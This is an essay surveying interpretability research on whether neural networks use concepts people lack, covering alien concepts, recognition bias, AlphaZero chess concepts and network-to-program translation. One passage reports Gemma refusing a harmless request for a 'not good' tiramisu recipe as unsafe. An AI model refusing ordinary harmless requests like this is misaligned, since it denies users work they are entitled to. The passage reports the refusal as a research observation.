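Slack would pass the last test if mathematicians used it to prove something about knots without mentioning the network. A network's output has already helped with a proof in a similar way. In *Mapping Uncharted Symmetries*, Cainelli, Luccioli and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to look for rules that assign numbers to certain ways of dividing points on a circle into groups. Two separate methods, one of which trained a network, suggested the same rule. That rule led to a direct proof of a symmetry in a case nobody had proved this way before, and Lean checked the proof. But the rule uses only existing concepts, so usefulness outside the network doesn't by itself indicate a new concept. The scaffolding map is also useful outside its network, because people can run it by hand, yet it is made of familiar parts.

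### What the concept of a group added

The history of groups shows how a new concept can connect earlier work. In 1640 Fermat stated that if p is a prime that doesn't divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. In the early 1770s Joseph-Louis Lagrange studied permutations of an equation's solutions. Around 1830 Évariste Galois used the word "group" for sets of such permutations, and in 1854 Arthur Cayley gave a more general definition that didn't require the elements to be permutations.

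With that definition, a single theorem covers both remainders and permutations, so they don't need separate proofs. In a finite group, repeating any element brings it back to the identity after a number of steps that divides the size of the group. This is because the powers of the element form a subgroup, whose cosets split the group into parts of equal size. The nonzero remainders modulo 7 form a group of six elements under multiplication, so 2⁶, or 64, must leave a remainder of 1, as Fermat stated. The permutations of five cards form a group of 120, so any way of shuffling five cards, repeated 120 times, restores the original order.

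The definition of a group takes only a few lines, and Lagrange would have understood it. He lacked the idea that these particular conditions were worth combining and naming. If a network relied on a notion like this, its mechanism would already have a short description in existing concepts, but researchers could take years to find it and might not recognise its importance when they did. More than 80 years passed between Lagrange's work on permutations and Cayley's definition of a group, so a notion found in a network today might look like a trick for a single task for a long time before anyone finds another use for it.

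## Mechanisms that people could not understand

An alien concept, the last of the five classes, is one that no explanation would enable people to understand. The concept of a group was only unfamiliar to Lagrange, who never had it but could have learned it from a page of explanation. Nobody has shown that a network uses an alien concept. Philosophers disagree about whether the idea of one makes sense, and a few experiments have tested whether people can learn things that a machine has learned and they haven't.

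### Alien concepts and explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define C_M as the set of concepts that a machine can understand, and C_H as the set that a person can understand. If C_H includes everything in C_M, the person can follow the machine's computation without learning anything new. Otherwise the machine has some concepts that the person lacks. The person may come to understand some of these through effort, translation or a good explanation. The rest are the alien concepts, C_A. Nobody can effectively translate them into human terms, and they affect the machine's computation, which excludes strange patterns that make no difference to it.

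If alien concepts accounted for most of a network's behaviour, interpretability research could not succeed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore conjecture the opposite in their Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In the strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, as long as the intelligence has implicit explanatory knowledge and belongs to a certain "explanatory complexity class". In the weak form, people can understand most of what is important. Both forms assume that people have plenty of time, concise explanations, memory aids and other tools.

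The idea comes from the theory of computation. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps some minds can likewise understand any other mind of the same class. The physicist David Deutsch defended a similar view in 2011. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not say what the class is, and they say that they give no arguments for the principle. They ask others to make it precise and then prove or refute it.

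The comparison with computers supports the principle less than it seems to, because simulating a network isn't the same as understanding it. People can simulate any network in principle, but someone with a pencil and enough paper could work through every multiplication in the addition network and get the right sum without noticing a wave.

The weak form also depends on what "most" means. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest the fraction of variance explained as one possible measure. But a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in a million contributes almost nothing to the variance, so by this measure the weak form could be true even if nobody could ever explain the model's most dangerous behaviour.

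### Properties that have no description

Pierucci and colleagues use set theory to argue that a network's activations allow more distinctions than people could ever describe. A network's state at any point in its computation is a list of activations. Let Z be the set of all possible states. Each property a state can have, such as "the fifth activation is positive", corresponds to a subset of Z, the states that have that property.

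The next premise is that every description, whether in words, formulas or computer code, is a finite string of symbols from some alphabet. We can list all such strings, starting with the shortest and putting strings of equal length in alphabetical order. Each string describes at most one property, so we can also list all the properties that have a description.

The last premise is an idealisation. Z would be infinite if activations could be any real numbers. Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain all the subsets of an infinite set. For any list of properties P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, we can choose a different state for each property and define a new property that disagrees with P₁ about the first state, with P₂ about the second, and so on, so it is not on the list.

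| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | **yes** | no | yes | yes |
| P₂ | no | **no** | yes | no |
| P₃ | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| P₄ | no | yes | no | **no** |
| New property | no | yes | no | yes |

The new property differs from every property on the list in at least one place, so the list was incomplete. Some properties of the idealised states therefore have no finite description.

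It doesn't follow that any network uses one of them, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. Most subsets of Z are arbitrary, and in their account, something counts as a representation only if it tracks a regularity and plays a part in the network's computation. They think experiments are needed to find out whether trained models contain representations that people can't interpret.

A real network could not use a property that has no finite description, because the network's list of weights is finite. "The states in which these weights make neuron 300 active", with the weights written out, is a very long but finite description. Any other property that the network computes can be described in the same way.

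The argument also has little to do with the limits of human understanding. It applies equally to sets of points on a ruler. Most of those sets have no finite description, but this has never hindered geometry. A finite description also doesn't make something understandable, as the list of weights shows.

Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that real networks have finitely many states. With N states there are 2ᴺ properties, and each can be described, if only by listing the states that have it. The difference between the properties people can and can't describe is therefore the length of the description. For example, ten neurons that are each either on or off have 1,024 states and about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ properties. A list of 1,024 yes-or-no answers can specify any of these properties, but fewer than one in 16 million has a description under 1,000 bits.

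Even this gap can be modest in a small network. The addition network accepts only 12,769 pairs of numbers, so it has at most that many states at the equals sign. Recording which states fall on either side of a distinction takes at most 12,769 bits, which is less than a page of text. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could list, so people would need a description shorter than a full list, and nobody can prove in general that none exists.

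### Too long, not yet learned, or out of reach

A person may fail to understand a mechanism simply because it is too long. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Their proof used a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians can follow any one case, but nobody can keep them all in mind. Llama3-8B does arithmetic with many narrow rules, which present a similar obstacle. Notes, software and patience all help with length, and the strong form of explanatory optimism allows for all three.

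Someone who lacks a concept, as the mathematician in 1700 lacked the Fourier transform, needs to be taught it, because patience alone won't help. If nobody has the concept yet, researchers have to develop it.

If a concept is beyond human understanding, neither more time nor better teaching will help people learn it. Researchers can't observe this directly. They can only see people repeatedly fail to learn the concept, which could also happen because the explanations are poor or an intermediate concept is missing. Repeated failure therefore can't prove that a concept is alien, although a single person learning it would disprove the claim.

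The boundary between a concept that is too long and one that people could never understand isn't sharp, even in principle. If the shortest definition of a concept filled a million pages, a team could check every page without any member seeing how the pages fit together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for sufficient time, which suggests that the concept is only too long. Someone who thinks that understanding has to happen in one person's mind would say that people could never understand it.

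### Davidson and Nagel

Philosophers debated untranslatable concepts before anyone looked for them in neural networks. In his 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Donald Davidson argued that the idea of a conceptual scheme nobody could translate into our language makes no sense. He assumed that anything with a conceptual scheme has a language. Our best reason to think that a creature's noises are a language is that we can work out some of what it is saying. Evidence that the noises cannot be translated at all is therefore also evidence that they are not a language.

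Davidson rejected the reply that an alien scheme could fit the world in its own way. He argued that a set of sentences fits the world only if the sentences are true, so an alien scheme would have to be true but untranslatable. He doubted that we can separate truth from translation. Following the logician Alfred Tarski, he held that an account of truth for German must imply statements such as "*Schnee ist weiß* is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of this statement translates the German sentence. Without any translation, we would not understand what it means for the sentence to be true.

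Davidson also considered languages that we can translate only in part. To translate anything, we have to assume that the speakers are right about most things. If a few of their remarks still make no sense to us, we can say either that they have a strange concept or that they have an ordinary concept and some strange beliefs. He thought that no evidence could force us to choose the first explanation.

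Davidson's argument fits networks imperfectly, because he wrote about speakers and activations are not sentences. But his challenge still applies, since it is unclear why a pattern of activations should be called a concept if nobody can say what it stands for. Pierucci and colleagues would answer that researchers can find the pattern repeatedly, change it and predict the effect on the output. This shows that the pattern has an effect, but it could be a mixture of several ordinary distinctions. To show that it tracks a single regularity, researchers have to say which inputs belong together, which already begins to translate it. But they might be able to list those inputs without seeing what they have in common.

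Thomas Nagel took the opposite side in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, also from 1974. He argued that bats probably have experiences that people can't imagine, and that there may be facts that humans could never state or comprehend. Pierucci and colleagues use the bat only as an analogy, because they study what a system distinguishes, not what its experience is like. The bat would be a poor example of an alien mechanism, because people understand echolocation well enough to build sonar.

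Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Nagel noted that some people have a permanent mental age of nine and can never understand general relativity. If everyone were like that, people would still have a language and many true beliefs, and relativity would still be true. Anyone who argued that there could be no truths beyond people's understanding would be wrong. According to Nagel, we could be in the same position relative to some higher kind of mind.

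The example is persuasive partly because we understand relativity and can see what these people are missing, but nobody can see what humanity as a whole is missing. An explanatory optimist could also reply that ordinary adults have crossed a threshold. A machine with too few basic operations can't compute everything, but once it has enough, adding more makes it faster without extending what it can compute. If understanding works the same way, which explanatory optimism has not proved, then no mind is beyond our understanding, though there may be lesser minds that can't understand us.

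Davidson and Nagel disagree most deeply about whether something can be possible if we could never recognise it. Nagel gives a good reason not to rule out alien concepts in advance, but Davidson gives a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have found one.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess can be used to test how much of a machine's knowledge people can learn. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Yet much of its knowledge is familiar. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its network.

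Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lack. They represented each concept by a direction in the network's activations. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game, so the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others that it rated lower. They then looked for a direction v, with most of its entries zero, such that

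v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the preferred and rejected continuations, respectively. For plans meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

Many of the resulting directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues had started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each concept, they then chose as a student an earlier version of the network that picked the same move as AlphaZero in fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

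To try to ensure novelty, Schut and colleagues applied a last filter. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. This measures what people have played, which can differ from what they know, since a grandmaster could be familiar with an idea that rarely appears in games.

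Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, took part in the experiment. Each worked on three or four concepts, which differed between players. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without names or explanations for the concepts, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

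| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

The paper gives the last result as 7 of 15, but its reported gain of 6 per cent fits 7 of 16. Together the players solved 13 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's continuations and 24 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two.

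One of the puzzles shows what the players were learning. The grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, where a black pawn could attack it by advancing to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so the detour is useful even though it seems to waste a move. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which are normally worth much less, and gain an advantage. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were not on h6.

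In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepares to sacrifice a pawn right in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept still improved, solving none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. So he may have learned to apply a concept that nobody can yet state.

The evidence for learning is encouraging but thin. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32, so the result is considerably less certain than reported. The new puzzles may also have been easier for some concepts, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random.

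Alternatively, the players may have learned only to expect surprising moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely for players who constantly look for such moves. In their experiments with student networks, training on a concept's positions helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The experiment with grandmasters had no such comparison. A second group that studied surprising but unrelated moves would have made the result much easier to interpret.

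Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, the experiment doesn't show how common alien concepts are. The grandmasters saw only concepts that another network had already learned from examples. Many concepts failed that earlier test, but they weren't necessarily alien. Some were useless outside a single position, and the student was a version of AlphaZero, not a person. The method also misses any concept that doesn't correspond to a single direction.

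It is also unclear whether the 13 concepts are new concepts in the sense of class 4. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the bishop move as a new combination of strategies that players already knew separately. That sounds more like a new procedure, although someone would have to state it briefly before we could classify it as one.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, call AlphaZero's chess concepts "alien, but learnable". They use "alien" for concepts that people don't have yet, and propose coining new words for those concepts. This classification follows Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, under which a learnable concept isn't alien.

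They accept that a long enough description in ordinary language might convey any concept, but a description is awkward to reuse or combine with other words. If English had no word for a house, people could describe one each time, but they would find it hard to talk about houseboats. A useful word also has to be general enough to reuse, unlike a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, and specific enough to convey something, unlike a word that applied to everything.

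To test the idea, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google. They gave each word its own embedding and trained only those embeddings. Each training example was a request containing a new word, with a preferred response and a rejected one. The word came to mean whatever made the model favour the preferred responses. The model behaves exactly as before when a request contains none of the new words, because its other weights didn't change.

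Two of the three experiments taught Gemma human concepts. In one, the researchers replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests for responses of at least several hundred words. Gemma had never met these minimum lengths in their test, but with the new word it often did. The other experiment used a new word for "diverse". Without it, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including a number chosen at random. Ten random guesses have a 69 per cent chance. With the new word, Gemma's guesses varied much more.

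Only the third experiment tried to teach people a concept from the machine. Gemma wrote several responses to each request and scored them, and the researchers trained a new word on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. The word was supposed to capture Gemma's own standard for a good response. When the researchers used it to ask for an extremely good tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an enthusiastic one, but when they asked for an extremely "not good" one, it refused and said that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. The researchers learned something from this, because Gemma did often give refusals its lowest scores.

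The effect was small. Gemma scored 50 responses of each kind, giving the "good" ones an average of 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" ones 3.2. Because Gemma did the scoring, the result shows that the word affects the model as intended, but not that people know what it means. Scientists can name something long before they understand it, and a word for an alien concept would work as well in a request as any other word. To test whether people had learned Gemma's concept, researchers could show them responses to requests that used the word and ask them to predict which of two new responses Gemma would prefer.

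## Whether only mechanisms that match known mathematics get recognised

Nearly every mechanism that researchers have worked out, including the Clock algorithm and the helix in GPT-J, uses mathematics that people knew before anyone trained the network. This may be because networks tend to compute this way, or also because researchers overlook mechanisms that don't match anything they know, which would be a recognition bias.

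The argument for such a bias has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers mostly study tasks whose solutions they already know.
2. Their tools can find only certain kinds of answer.
3. They publish the mechanisms they can name and leave out the others.
4. A record full of known mathematics is therefore poor evidence of what networks contain.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 100 of 200 networks use known mathematics and the other 100 use something else. Researchers recognise 60 per cent of the mechanisms in the first group but only 5 per cent in the second, and they publish a report on each one they recognise. Known mathematics then appears in 60 of the 65 reports, or 92 per cent, although only half of the networks use it.

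In general, the odds of known mathematics in the reports depend on two things:

odds in the reports = odds in the networks × (recognition rate for known mathematics / recognition rate for the rest)

In the example, the odds in the networks are 1 to 1 and the recognition rates differ by a factor of 12, so the odds in the reports are 12 to 1. Other invented numbers lead to the same reports:

| Invented case | Networks that use known mathematics | Known mechanisms recognised | Other mechanisms recognised | Reports that show known mathematics | Networks left unexplained |
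|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 92% | 60% | 60% | 92% | 40% |
| Bias | 50% | 60% | 5% | 92% | 67.5% |
| Strong bias | 20% | 60% | 1.3% | 92% | 87% |

The number of unexplained networks differs between the three cases, but that number does not by itself show whether recognition is biased. If researchers recognised 32.5 per cent of both kinds of mechanism, and 92 per cent of networks used known mathematics, 67.5 per cent would again remain unexplained, even though there was no bias. To settle the question, researchers have to find out what the unexplained networks do.

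Researchers recognised the Pizza algorithm and the scaffolding map although neither was in the literature, so the most extreme form of the argument is wrong. But both combine familiar parts, so a recognition bias could still cause researchers to miss mechanisms that depend on a new concept.

### Familiar tasks

Grigsby and colleagues compared their study of reflections with earlier ones on modular addition and finite groups, and remarked that in all of those "the solution itself was well-known". As they reasonably pointed out, choosing such tasks lets researchers check a proposed mechanism against an algorithm they already have. Their own task also had a known algorithm.

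Researchers sometimes select tasks openly. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that translates networks into computer programs. They wrote 62 tasks by hand and favoured ones whose known algorithms use majorities, minimums, maximums or absolute values, because they expected their networks to learn these easily. They discarded every task that the networks failed to learn perfectly.

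But a well-known task doesn't guarantee a well-known mechanism. Zhong and colleagues, whose study is among those Grigsby and colleagues list, knew all the right answers in advance but had never seen the Pizza algorithm. Nanda and colleagues knew how to add on a clock face but didn't expect their network's method. In the dispute over cosets, two teams of experts knew the group thoroughly but disagreed about the procedure.

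The choice of tasks may bias the record in a less direct way. Mathematicians have studied addition and symmetry for centuries, so almost any procedure for them will resemble something in the literature. Weather forecasting has no such literature, so researchers who examined a network trained to do it might recognise much less. The familiarity of the tasks is therefore a good reason not to generalise from modular addition to other tasks, but it gives little reason to doubt the findings about modular addition itself.

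### Theory in the tools

Philosophers of science call an observation theory-laden if it depends on what the observer already assumes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every explanation of a network is theory-laden, and that researchers can't avoid this by relying on the data alone. Their example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers who use it assume that few features are active at a time and that each one corresponds to a direction in the activations, even though they don't specify which features to look for. With some popular versions, they also assume that a feature is seldom both weak and important.

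Better engineering can't remove such assumptions altogether. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a result that no method can separate mixed features in general without assuming something about their structure. Explanations are also meant for people, so what counts as a good one depends on the concepts those people start with.

The line-length study of Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how much the choice of tool can affect what researchers recognise. Gurnee and colleagues would have seen ten separate detectors if they had looked only at the list of features. They saw a single curve because they also examined the shape of the activations.

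Pierucci and colleagues make a similar complaint about how researchers search for concepts. Training a probe requires labelled examples. Network Dissection compares parts of an image network with a fixed list of visual concepts, such as objects, textures and colours. Even when a method needs no labels, researchers commonly judge its results by whether people can name them.

Pierucci and colleagues connect this to a puzzle they call a "Fermi paradox of distributional semantics". The physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have asked why nobody had seen any extraterrestrials in such a large universe. Similarly, a network could encode information in an enormous number of ways, yet researchers keep finding concepts that people already have. Pierucci and colleagues answer that the findings are biased because researchers designed their tools largely to detect familiar concepts.

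The paradox is weaker than it looks, because almost all the possible distinctions are arbitrary and a network has no reason to use them. Pierucci and colleagues also accept that language models should share many human concepts because they learn from human text. But learning from human text can't explain the Fourier waves in small networks, because those networks were trained only on sums.

Researchers can also use a tool based on a theory to find out that the theory is wrong. Zhong and colleagues used the Clock algorithm to show that one of their networks didn't follow it.

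The Clock algorithm multiplies coordinates of a by coordinates of b. A small change to the embedding of a therefore generally affects an answer's score differently from the same change to the embedding of b. Zhong and colleagues calculated how similar the two effects were, on a scale where 100 per cent means they point in the same direction. The network with ordinary attention scored 33.36 per cent. The one with fixed attention scored 99.37 per cent, which fits a method that starts by averaging the two embeddings, as the Pizza algorithm does, but doesn't fit the Clock algorithm.

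Zhong and colleagues still had to come up with the Pizza algorithm. Testing a network against a familiar theory can show that the network does something else, but it gives few hints about what. If the network had used a new concept, the same test would have ruled out the Clock algorithm, but the researchers might not have found an alternative.

### Networks that nobody has explained

The premise about publication is the hardest to test, because unpublished failures leave no public record. However, some researchers count their failures, as Lindsey and colleagues did with their prompts and Wu and colleagues did with their S5 networks.

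Zhong and colleagues set aside most of the networks they trained and limited their main results to those whose number embeddings form circles. To select these, they took the four most important directions in each embedding and calculated how much of each a single wave could account for. They called a network circular if the average was at least 99.5 per cent.

| Layers in the transformer | Circular networks |
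|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

Networks that failed this test could also add without errors. The embeddings formed a line in some of them and a curve in three dimensions in others. Zhong and colleagues showed examples in an appendix but left the analysis for later, and these networks did not become well known as the Clock and Pizza algorithms did.

About two thirds of the one-layer networks therefore had no full explanation, which is coincidentally close to the 67.5 per cent in the invented example. The test for circles is strict, so this result doesn't mean that half of all networks use unknown mathematics. If two of the four directions each mixed two waves equally, a network would score only 75 per cent, even though its embedding would contain nothing but waves.

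Zhong and colleagues compare the three-dimensional curves to Lissajous figures, which a point traces when each of its coordinates follows its own wave. Familiar mathematics may therefore be enough to explain those networks too. The lines are more puzzling, because a line doesn't wrap around like a clock face. A network with such an embedding must do something more, perhaps in other directions or later layers.

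These networks would be a good place to look for unfamiliar mechanisms. They are small, they do a task everyone understands, and researchers can train as many as they like. Zhong and colleagues ended their paper by asking how to find and interpret unfamiliar algorithms systematically.

### Simplicity as a rival explanation

Known mathematics may dominate the record of identified mechanisms because much of it is simple. If mathematicians and training both tend to find simple solutions early, they will often find the same ones, and researchers will recognise these even if they have no bias towards familiar mathematics.

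*Communication with Alien Intelligence* (Minsky, 1985) makes an argument of this kind about extraterrestrials. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, thought that people could talk to aliens about numbers because any evolving intelligence would come across the same arithmetic. He based this on what he called the sparseness principle, which says that when fairly simple processes produce two similar things, they tend to be identical, because anything similar but different is far more complicated.

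Minsky's evidence came from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They listed Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols by following a finite set of rules, and examined what the machines did. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input, and most repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky concluded that any search through simple processes would find many of these counting machines long before it found a different way to count.

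Minsky also tried to alter arithmetic slightly. If someone removes the number 4 and says that 2 + 2 is 5, then 5, 7 and 9 must all be even. Once everything is consistent again, the numbers have new names but the same properties. If someone instead makes 139 and 145 equal, then 6 must equal 0, so 4 + 5 is 3. Minsky dismissed this second system as useless for keeping track of real things.

That last example is addition modulo 6, a smaller version of the task that Nanda and colleagues gave their network. We tell time with the same kind of arithmetic, so at least one simple system close to ordinary arithmetic is useful, and the islands in Minsky's picture may be less isolated than he thought. Minsky himself called his argument "very weak" and allowed that it might apply only to fairly early stages in the evolution of a mind.

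The principle also applies better to what a network computes than to how it computes it. There may be only one simple operation that behaves like addition, but there are several simple ways to carry it out. The Clock and Pizza algorithms, for example, are similar but not identical, and neither is far more complicated than the other.

Simplicity also depends on the machine. Lengthening a string was easy for Minsky's Turing machines, while rotating a point is easy for a network made of matrix multiplications. A procedure could be simple for a network and still look strange to people, which would weaken the link between simplicity and familiarity.

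Schiffman trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53 and found that long training with weight decay increased the number of frequencies they used. The part of the activations that mattered for the task grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. When he turned weight decay off after the networks had learned to generalise, they kept only a few frequencies. These results complicate earlier explanations, because weight decay seems to favour simplicity and had seemed a likely reason why networks use so few frequencies.

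Weight decay penalises the squares of the weights. Suppose one frequency with strength 1 gives the right answer a large enough lead. Two equally useful frequencies with strength ½ each give the same lead, but their squares add up to only ½. The penalty is therefore lowest when the network spreads the strength over every useful frequency, at least if the frequencies don't interfere with each other. Training may well favour simple solutions, but by a measure like this penalty rather than by the number of parts or the length of an explanation. In this case the explanation is still fairly short, because the network just uses every useful frequency.

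### What each explanation predicts

Recognition bias and simplicity could both contribute to the record, but they give us reason to expect different results from experiments not designed to find known mathematics.

| Experiment | Expected result if bias explains the record | Expected result if simplicity explains the record |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists predict a mechanism before anyone opens the network | Most predictions fail | Many predictions succeed |
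| Researchers examine networks with planted mechanisms | They miss more unfamiliar ones than equally long familiar ones | Familiarity makes little difference |
| Software translates networks into programs | Many networks that generalise have no short, familiar program | Most networks that generalise have one |
| Researchers locate important activations before naming them | Many remain unnamed | Most turn out to be known mathematics in other coordinates |

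The table leaves out similarity between networks because it wouldn't settle the question. If many networks learned the same mechanism, that would suggest that training favours it, as the simplicity explanation requires. But separately trained systems could also converge on a distinction that people have no concept for, as Pierucci and colleagues point out.

### Predictions and planted mechanisms

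The simplest experiment is to ask specialists how they expect a network to solve a new task, then publish their answers before anyone examines the weights. This would also answer the hindsight objection to the Fourier method, since the only reports that anyone predicted that method are second-hand.

The predictions would have to be detailed. Someone who had predicted the Clock algorithm for the network with fixed attention would have been right about the circles but wrong about the next step. A prediction of "waves" would have counted as a success in both networks without distinguishing between them.

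Pierucci and colleagues propose similar rules for experiments on activations. Researchers would look for candidate structures in one set of data, fix their procedure, and then test the effects on new data. They would also specify two statistical models in advance and compare them. Under the first, changing the candidate has a specific effect, while under the second, any change of that size would disturb the network equally. The Bayes factor is the probability of the new data under the first model divided by their probability under the second, and a value above 1 favours a specific effect.

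Fixing the procedure in advance matters because researchers can test many candidates. If they tested 1,000 candidates that did nothing, and each had a 1 per cent chance of seeming to have an effect, they would expect about ten false discoveries. Pierucci and colleagues report no results from this procedure, and it tests only whether a structure affects what the network does. It would need another step to test whether specialists can foresee a mechanism.

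Researchers could measure recognition rates more directly by planting mechanisms in networks. Michaud and colleagues mention 2023 work by David Lindner and others, who used a tool called Tracr to convert ordinary computer code into the weights of a network. Researchers could use such a tool to build some networks from textbook algorithms and others from equally long but unfamiliar programs, such as the strange tests for prime numbers in *Alien Coding*. A second team that had not seen the programs would then try to work out what each network does.

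The results would replace the invented 60 and 5 per cent with measured rates, at least for this kind of network. No published study seems to have compared familiar and unfamiliar mechanisms in this way. A network built from code is probably tidier than a trained one, so the second team might do better than researchers usually do. But that would affect both rates, and the difference between them would still be informative.

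### Translating networks into programs

Michaud and colleagues built MIPS, software for automatically translating recurrent neural networks into Python programs. For each task, they trained networks of various sizes and searched for the smallest one that made no errors in testing. MIPS then simplifies that network's weights and groups its hidden states into clusters. It tries to interpret the clusters as combinations of bits or whole numbers, and if that works, it looks for short formulas that lead from one state to the next. The process doesn't use any code that people have written for the task.

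MIPS found a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. For binary addition, the network's hidden states formed four clusters, which encoded two bits: the next digit of the answer and the digit to carry. The network had learned the binary version of column addition from examples alone. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds without carrying, even though its training text must contain many descriptions of that method.

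All 62 networks did their tasks perfectly, so each had learned a correct method, but MIPS could not explain almost half of them. It failed on tasks that need no new mathematics, such as keeping a running total modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8, finding the largest number so far, and checking whether brackets balance.

Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of MIPS's failures. In some networks, the hidden states were too noisy for MIPS to convert to exact whole numbers. Others, such as those for finding the most frequent number, stored continuous quantities, which MIPS isn't designed to handle. For at least one failed task, a person could still have found the formula by looking at the table of states. A tool's failure is therefore only weak evidence of an unfamiliar mechanism.

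One of MIPS's successes shows that a simple mechanism can look strange at first. A network had learned to add the last five numbers in a list. Without simplifying the weights, MIPS produced a program with five variables that started at values such as 198 and 483. At each step, the program mixed the variables together and added constants such as 190 and 480. With the weights simplified, the program just stored the last five numbers and added them. Both programs give the same outputs, but only the second looks like something a person would write.

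Michaud and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, to write programs for the tasks from examples. It solved 30 tasks but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. Newer models would probably do better, so the comparison is out of date. For recognition bias, it matters more that software without access to human algorithms could in principle extract a new algorithm. Michaud and colleagues mention this possibility but don't report finding one.

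Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to small transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, such as collecting information from selected positions in the input. They first translated the whole network into a RASP program, which is always possible if the network's normalisation steps, which rescale the activations, can be replaced by linear operations. The program can be exponentially large, so they removed the parts that had little effect on the output. They also replaced learned matrices with simple ones from a library, such as one that selects the previous position, wherever the program still behaved like the network.

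A translation of a network into a program counted as faithful if the program gave the same response as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs. For networks that also worked on longer inputs than those in training, the method often produced short, readable programs. One found the most common symbol by counting, another copied text by looking for an earlier occurrence, and another counted brackets. These programs matched what theorists had already proposed. The method didn't succeed on networks that failed on longer inputs.

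This contrast is the best evidence so far for the simplicity explanation. The same method, used on both kinds of network, found familiar programs mainly in those that had learned a general solution. If bias alone were responsible, there would be no obvious reason for the method's success to depend on how well a network handles long inputs. The result also fits the many narrow rules in Llama3-8B, for which nobody has a short description.

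Huang and colleagues found that their assumption about normalisation tends to hold for networks that generalise to longer inputs. If it fails for other networks, the translation may go wrong before anyone looks for a program, and the method could then miss a short but unfamiliar program in those networks. However, the method doesn't require every step to match the library. If no simple matrix works, the learned one stays in the program, where researchers can see that something remains unexplained.

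*Weights to Code*, also from 2026, extracts readable programs from a type of network called the Discrete Transformer. This is less direct evidence about ordinary transformers, because the results may not carry over to them.

### Locating structure before naming it

Pierucci and colleagues recommend separating identification from interpretation. Researchers identify a structure when they can find it repeatedly and changing it has consistent effects. They interpret it when they can say what it represents. Most studies begin with a concept and look for it in the network, but a search for unfamiliar concepts has to begin with the network's own structure.

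A good candidate for an unfamiliar concept would be easy to identify but hard to interpret. It would recur across many inputs, and changing it would have specific effects that equally large random changes did not. People's names for it would be vague or keep changing. Its effects could also be unfamiliar. For example, changing it might make it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a". Researchers could measure this effect accurately without knowing why a network would learn to produce it.

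Schiffman's method comes closest to this in practice. It finds the directions in which a network's activations vary a lot and strongly affect the output. He calls the space they span an algorithmic core if ablations show that it is necessary and sufficient for the task. He then fits a matrix describing how the core changes from one step to the next, and looks for a pattern in the matrix.

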